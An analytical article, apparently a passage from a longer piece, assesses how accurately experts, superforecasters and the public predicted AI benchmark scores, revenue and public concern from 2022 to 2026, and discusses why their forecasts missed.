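| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognizing pictures altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. They had expected MATH to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast.

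The contest had some weaknesses. Prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and on some questions the website limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast without that limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

Google published Minerva's record MATH score on June 30, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low. When scores jump like this, the error on a single closing date is a poor measure of the forecasters' skill.

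By June 2023 the records were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared several groups' forecasts with these results. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did best, and Steinhardt was a close second. Both results were well within the ranges he had given. Hypermind's forecasters did worst and again missed MMLU by a wide margin. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

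Hallway conversations had given Steinhardt the impression that AI experts were even worse than the contest's forecasters at predicting AI progress. When experts had to write down numbers, with a little money at stake, they did better than the superforecasters. This suggests that casual impressions of AI progress are less reliable than considered forecasts from the same kind of people, though experts who volunteer for a contest may also be better forecasters than those who don't.

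### The 2022 tournament and the expert panel

Those experts and superforecasters took part in a larger tournament in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions to come due. These are the probabilities the two groups had given to what happened on the main AI questions:

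| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on each of these questions. But over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' usual skill doesn't seem to have carried over to AI.

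The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

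A reader of that report pointed out that the score was based on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model that could solve 14% of such problems would get five or more right about 5% of the time, and a record score is especially likely to be inflated by luck because it is the highest among many models. The experts were probably too cautious, but this result doesn't prove that progress was four years ahead of their forecast.

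In April and May 2026, the panel predicted what METR's time horizon at 80% success, then 1.5 hours, would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

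### AI Digest's survey for 2025

Forecasters did much better in a survey that the website AI Digest opened in late 2024. It drew 421 people, mostly through X and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
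|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

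The median forecast was very close on two benchmarks, too low on two, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The curve that Pimpale and colleagues fitted had predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as the median forecast.

Some of these results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, and some forecasters predicted scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.8. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so forecasters were partly predicting scores on a version of the test that didn't exist yet.

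The forecasts for Cybench were far off because many forecasters expected companies to withhold high hacking scores, since publishing them would invite scrutiny. They were predicting what companies would report as well as what models could do, so the error doesn't necessarily mean they misjudged the models' abilities.

### A bet on five pictures

Benchmark questions at least come with a scoring rule. In the 2022 post where he retested GPT-3, Scott Alexander also described a $100 bet with a reader about image generators. Generators at the time could draw all the objects in a complicated prompt but often got the relations between them wrong. Alexander bet that a model would get such scenes right by June 2025.

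Alexander and his opponent agreed on five prompts. One asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The model would make ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten was correct in every detail. This rule tests what a model can do at its best, because one correct picture in ten is enough.

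Three months later Alexander claimed victory based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not produce pictures of people, so the prompts used robots instead. Readers disputed whether robots counted and whether the details were correct, and Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025 GPT-4o's image generator produced all five scenes correctly, which settled the bet in his favour.

The bet clearly specified the prompts, the number of tries and the pass mark, but people could still disagree about what counted as "correct in every detail". The ability arrived in 2022 on a generous reading and in 2025 on a strict one. That gap covers nearly the whole length of the bet, so estimates of the speed of progress based on it would vary greatly depending on the judge.

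Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, had similar trouble with ten forecasts about tasks AI might be able to do by the end of 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, scores them as of August. The clearest success was in mathematics, where several AI systems got perfect marks at the 2026 Olympiad. Contest officials set and mark those problems, so there was little to argue about.

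Cotra had to interpret her own wording to judge some of her forecasts. She had doubted that AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but people told her that it couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper itself. She considered the forecast beaten "in spirit". She also asked two AI models whether an agent could organize a child's birthday party. One answered that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and the other answered that it hadn't. Cotra left the question open.

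A company can also change the ratings that a forecasting question depends on before the question is resolved. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose, including their ability to persuade people. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, so the question about persuasion could not be answered.

The Forecasting Research Institute settles some of its questions by whether most of its panel will later say that something is true, for example that artificial general intelligence exists. This gives every such question an answer, but forecasters then have to predict opinions as well as technology. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after a reader found an error in how it had presented one of these questions.

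### Right about scores, wrong about effects

AI Digest's forecasters were much better at predicting benchmark scores than AI's effects. They expected about half the revenue that the three companies reached and three times as much public concern as there was. More than a third of them also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the answer 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, 73% of the time for public concern, and 58% of the time for revenue.

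Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. That is still well below the actual $30.4 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

Other forecasters made different combinations of errors:

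| Forecasts | Benchmark scores | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament, results to mid-2023 | too low | computing power and number of papers too high |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | about right overall | revenue too low, public concern too high |
| Cotra's forecasts for 2025 | mostly too high | revenue far too low, public concern too high |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | about right | revenue too high, as of spring 2026 |

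The first row comes from *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), which analysed 69 questions. The tournament's forecasts on economic subjects, such as the value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain that. Prieto doubts that some of the other measures are very informative about AI, such as one concerning the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

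Cotra came third in AI Digest's survey, ahead of nearly everyone else, but her revenue forecast of about $17 billion, reported by Planned Obsolescence, was too low. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* finds that the benchmark predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* came true, but that revenue in spring 2026 was well behind the roughly $100 billion a year the essay had sketched. AI revenue has grown quickly since then.

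These forecasters were right about scores but not about effects. Their revenue forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so no single correction, such as doubling every forecast, would have fixed them all. Revenue depends on prices, competition and how many companies buy the product, which benchmarks don't measure. Forecasters also had far less past data on revenue than on test scores.

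### Were forecasters too cautious about trends?

One explanation for the low forecasts is that people see a trend but don't believe it will continue. The Cybench forecasts fit this explanation, since some forecasters ignored the benchmark's past growth and said the tasks looked hard. The panel's forecasts of when the 80% time horizon will reach eight hours fit it too. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. The horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and even at METR's older doubling time of seven months, it would reach eight hours in September 2027.

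But the panel's forecast for the end of 2026 was too low because the experts followed the old trend after progress had sped up, not because they were cautious in this sense. The same seven-month doubling gives 3.4 hours by the end of December, exactly their median. Cotra did much the same. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. Planned Obsolescence (2026) already considered this much too low by early March, after METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Her forecast of 169 for Epoch AI's capability index, based on one year's usual growth, has held up better. In October two models just behind the leaders were at 166.

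In the 2022 tournament, the same groups that underestimated AI were far too optimistic about green technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their errors on AI either. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

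In that tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either a simple program that extended current trends or one that assumed nothing would change. The no-change program would have given very poor forecasts of MATH scores. Both programs did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so their success isn't strong evidence for extrapolating AI benchmarks.

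### Did new training methods take them by surprise?

The other explanation is that forecasters didn't know about methods that were about to change the trend, as happened with MATH. The benchmark's makers had found that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and warned that substantial progress would require better algorithms. Anyone who extended that trend to June 2022 would have been badly wrong. Minerva broke it by training further on mathematical text, working step by step, and choosing the most common of many answers. Before the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament took Minerva into account, they gave a 95% chance that the MATH record in 2024 would be no higher than 55%.

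FrontierMath allows a more direct test, because OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering AI Digest's survey. The announcement raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this already exceeded the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025, which was still a year away. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those made after it were about 10 points too high. Different people answered before and after, but a change that large is hard to explain without the announcement.

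Learning about o3 made the forecasts more accurate, but people overreacted to it. Epoch AI's reviewer did too, and in May 2025 expected a score clearly above 50%. Part of the problem was that o3's 24% score came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI's measurements decided the final result, and its best measurement of o3 was about 19%.

Forecasters can allow for new methods without knowing what they will be. In July 2022 Steinhardt listed possible sources of progress on the MATH benchmark and thought a gain of 14 points was easy to imagine. The actual gain was about 18 points. Steinhardt attributes roughly 11 of these to a larger, better-trained model and 8 to training the model on its own step-by-step solutions, with a small loss from using less mathematical text. He hadn't expected models to be trained on their own solutions, but he had allowed for several improvements of about that size.

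Surprise at new methods accounts for the largest forecasting errors, on MATH and FrontierMath, and neglect of trends accounts for some smaller ones. Forecasters who neglect trends should extrapolate more, while those who expect surprises should give wider ranges, especially at the upper end.

### How little a few contests can settle

These contests provide fewer independent tests than they seem to. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both asked about MATH and MMLU, so Minerva's and GPT-4's scores proved forecasts wrong in both. Questions within one contest aren't independent either, because a better general model raises most of the scores together. Five accurate forecasts for 2025 may show only that AI progressed at about the speed the forecasters expected that year.

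They also can't show which kind of forecaster to trust. AI Digest's forecasters expected very fast progress, which may be why they did better than the superforecasters of 2022. But within the survey, those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 did slightly worse than those with longer timelines, though the difference could easily be luck.

Whether forecasts appear to overestimate or underestimate AI progress depends on whose forecasts are collected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that well-known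 public predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, and notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to have high expectations of AI.

A contest about a single benchmark can't run for long. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. After that, forecasts will look accurate simply because the score can't rise much further.

There is also no evidence yet that skill at short-term forecasts carries over to long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions that have come due had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030.
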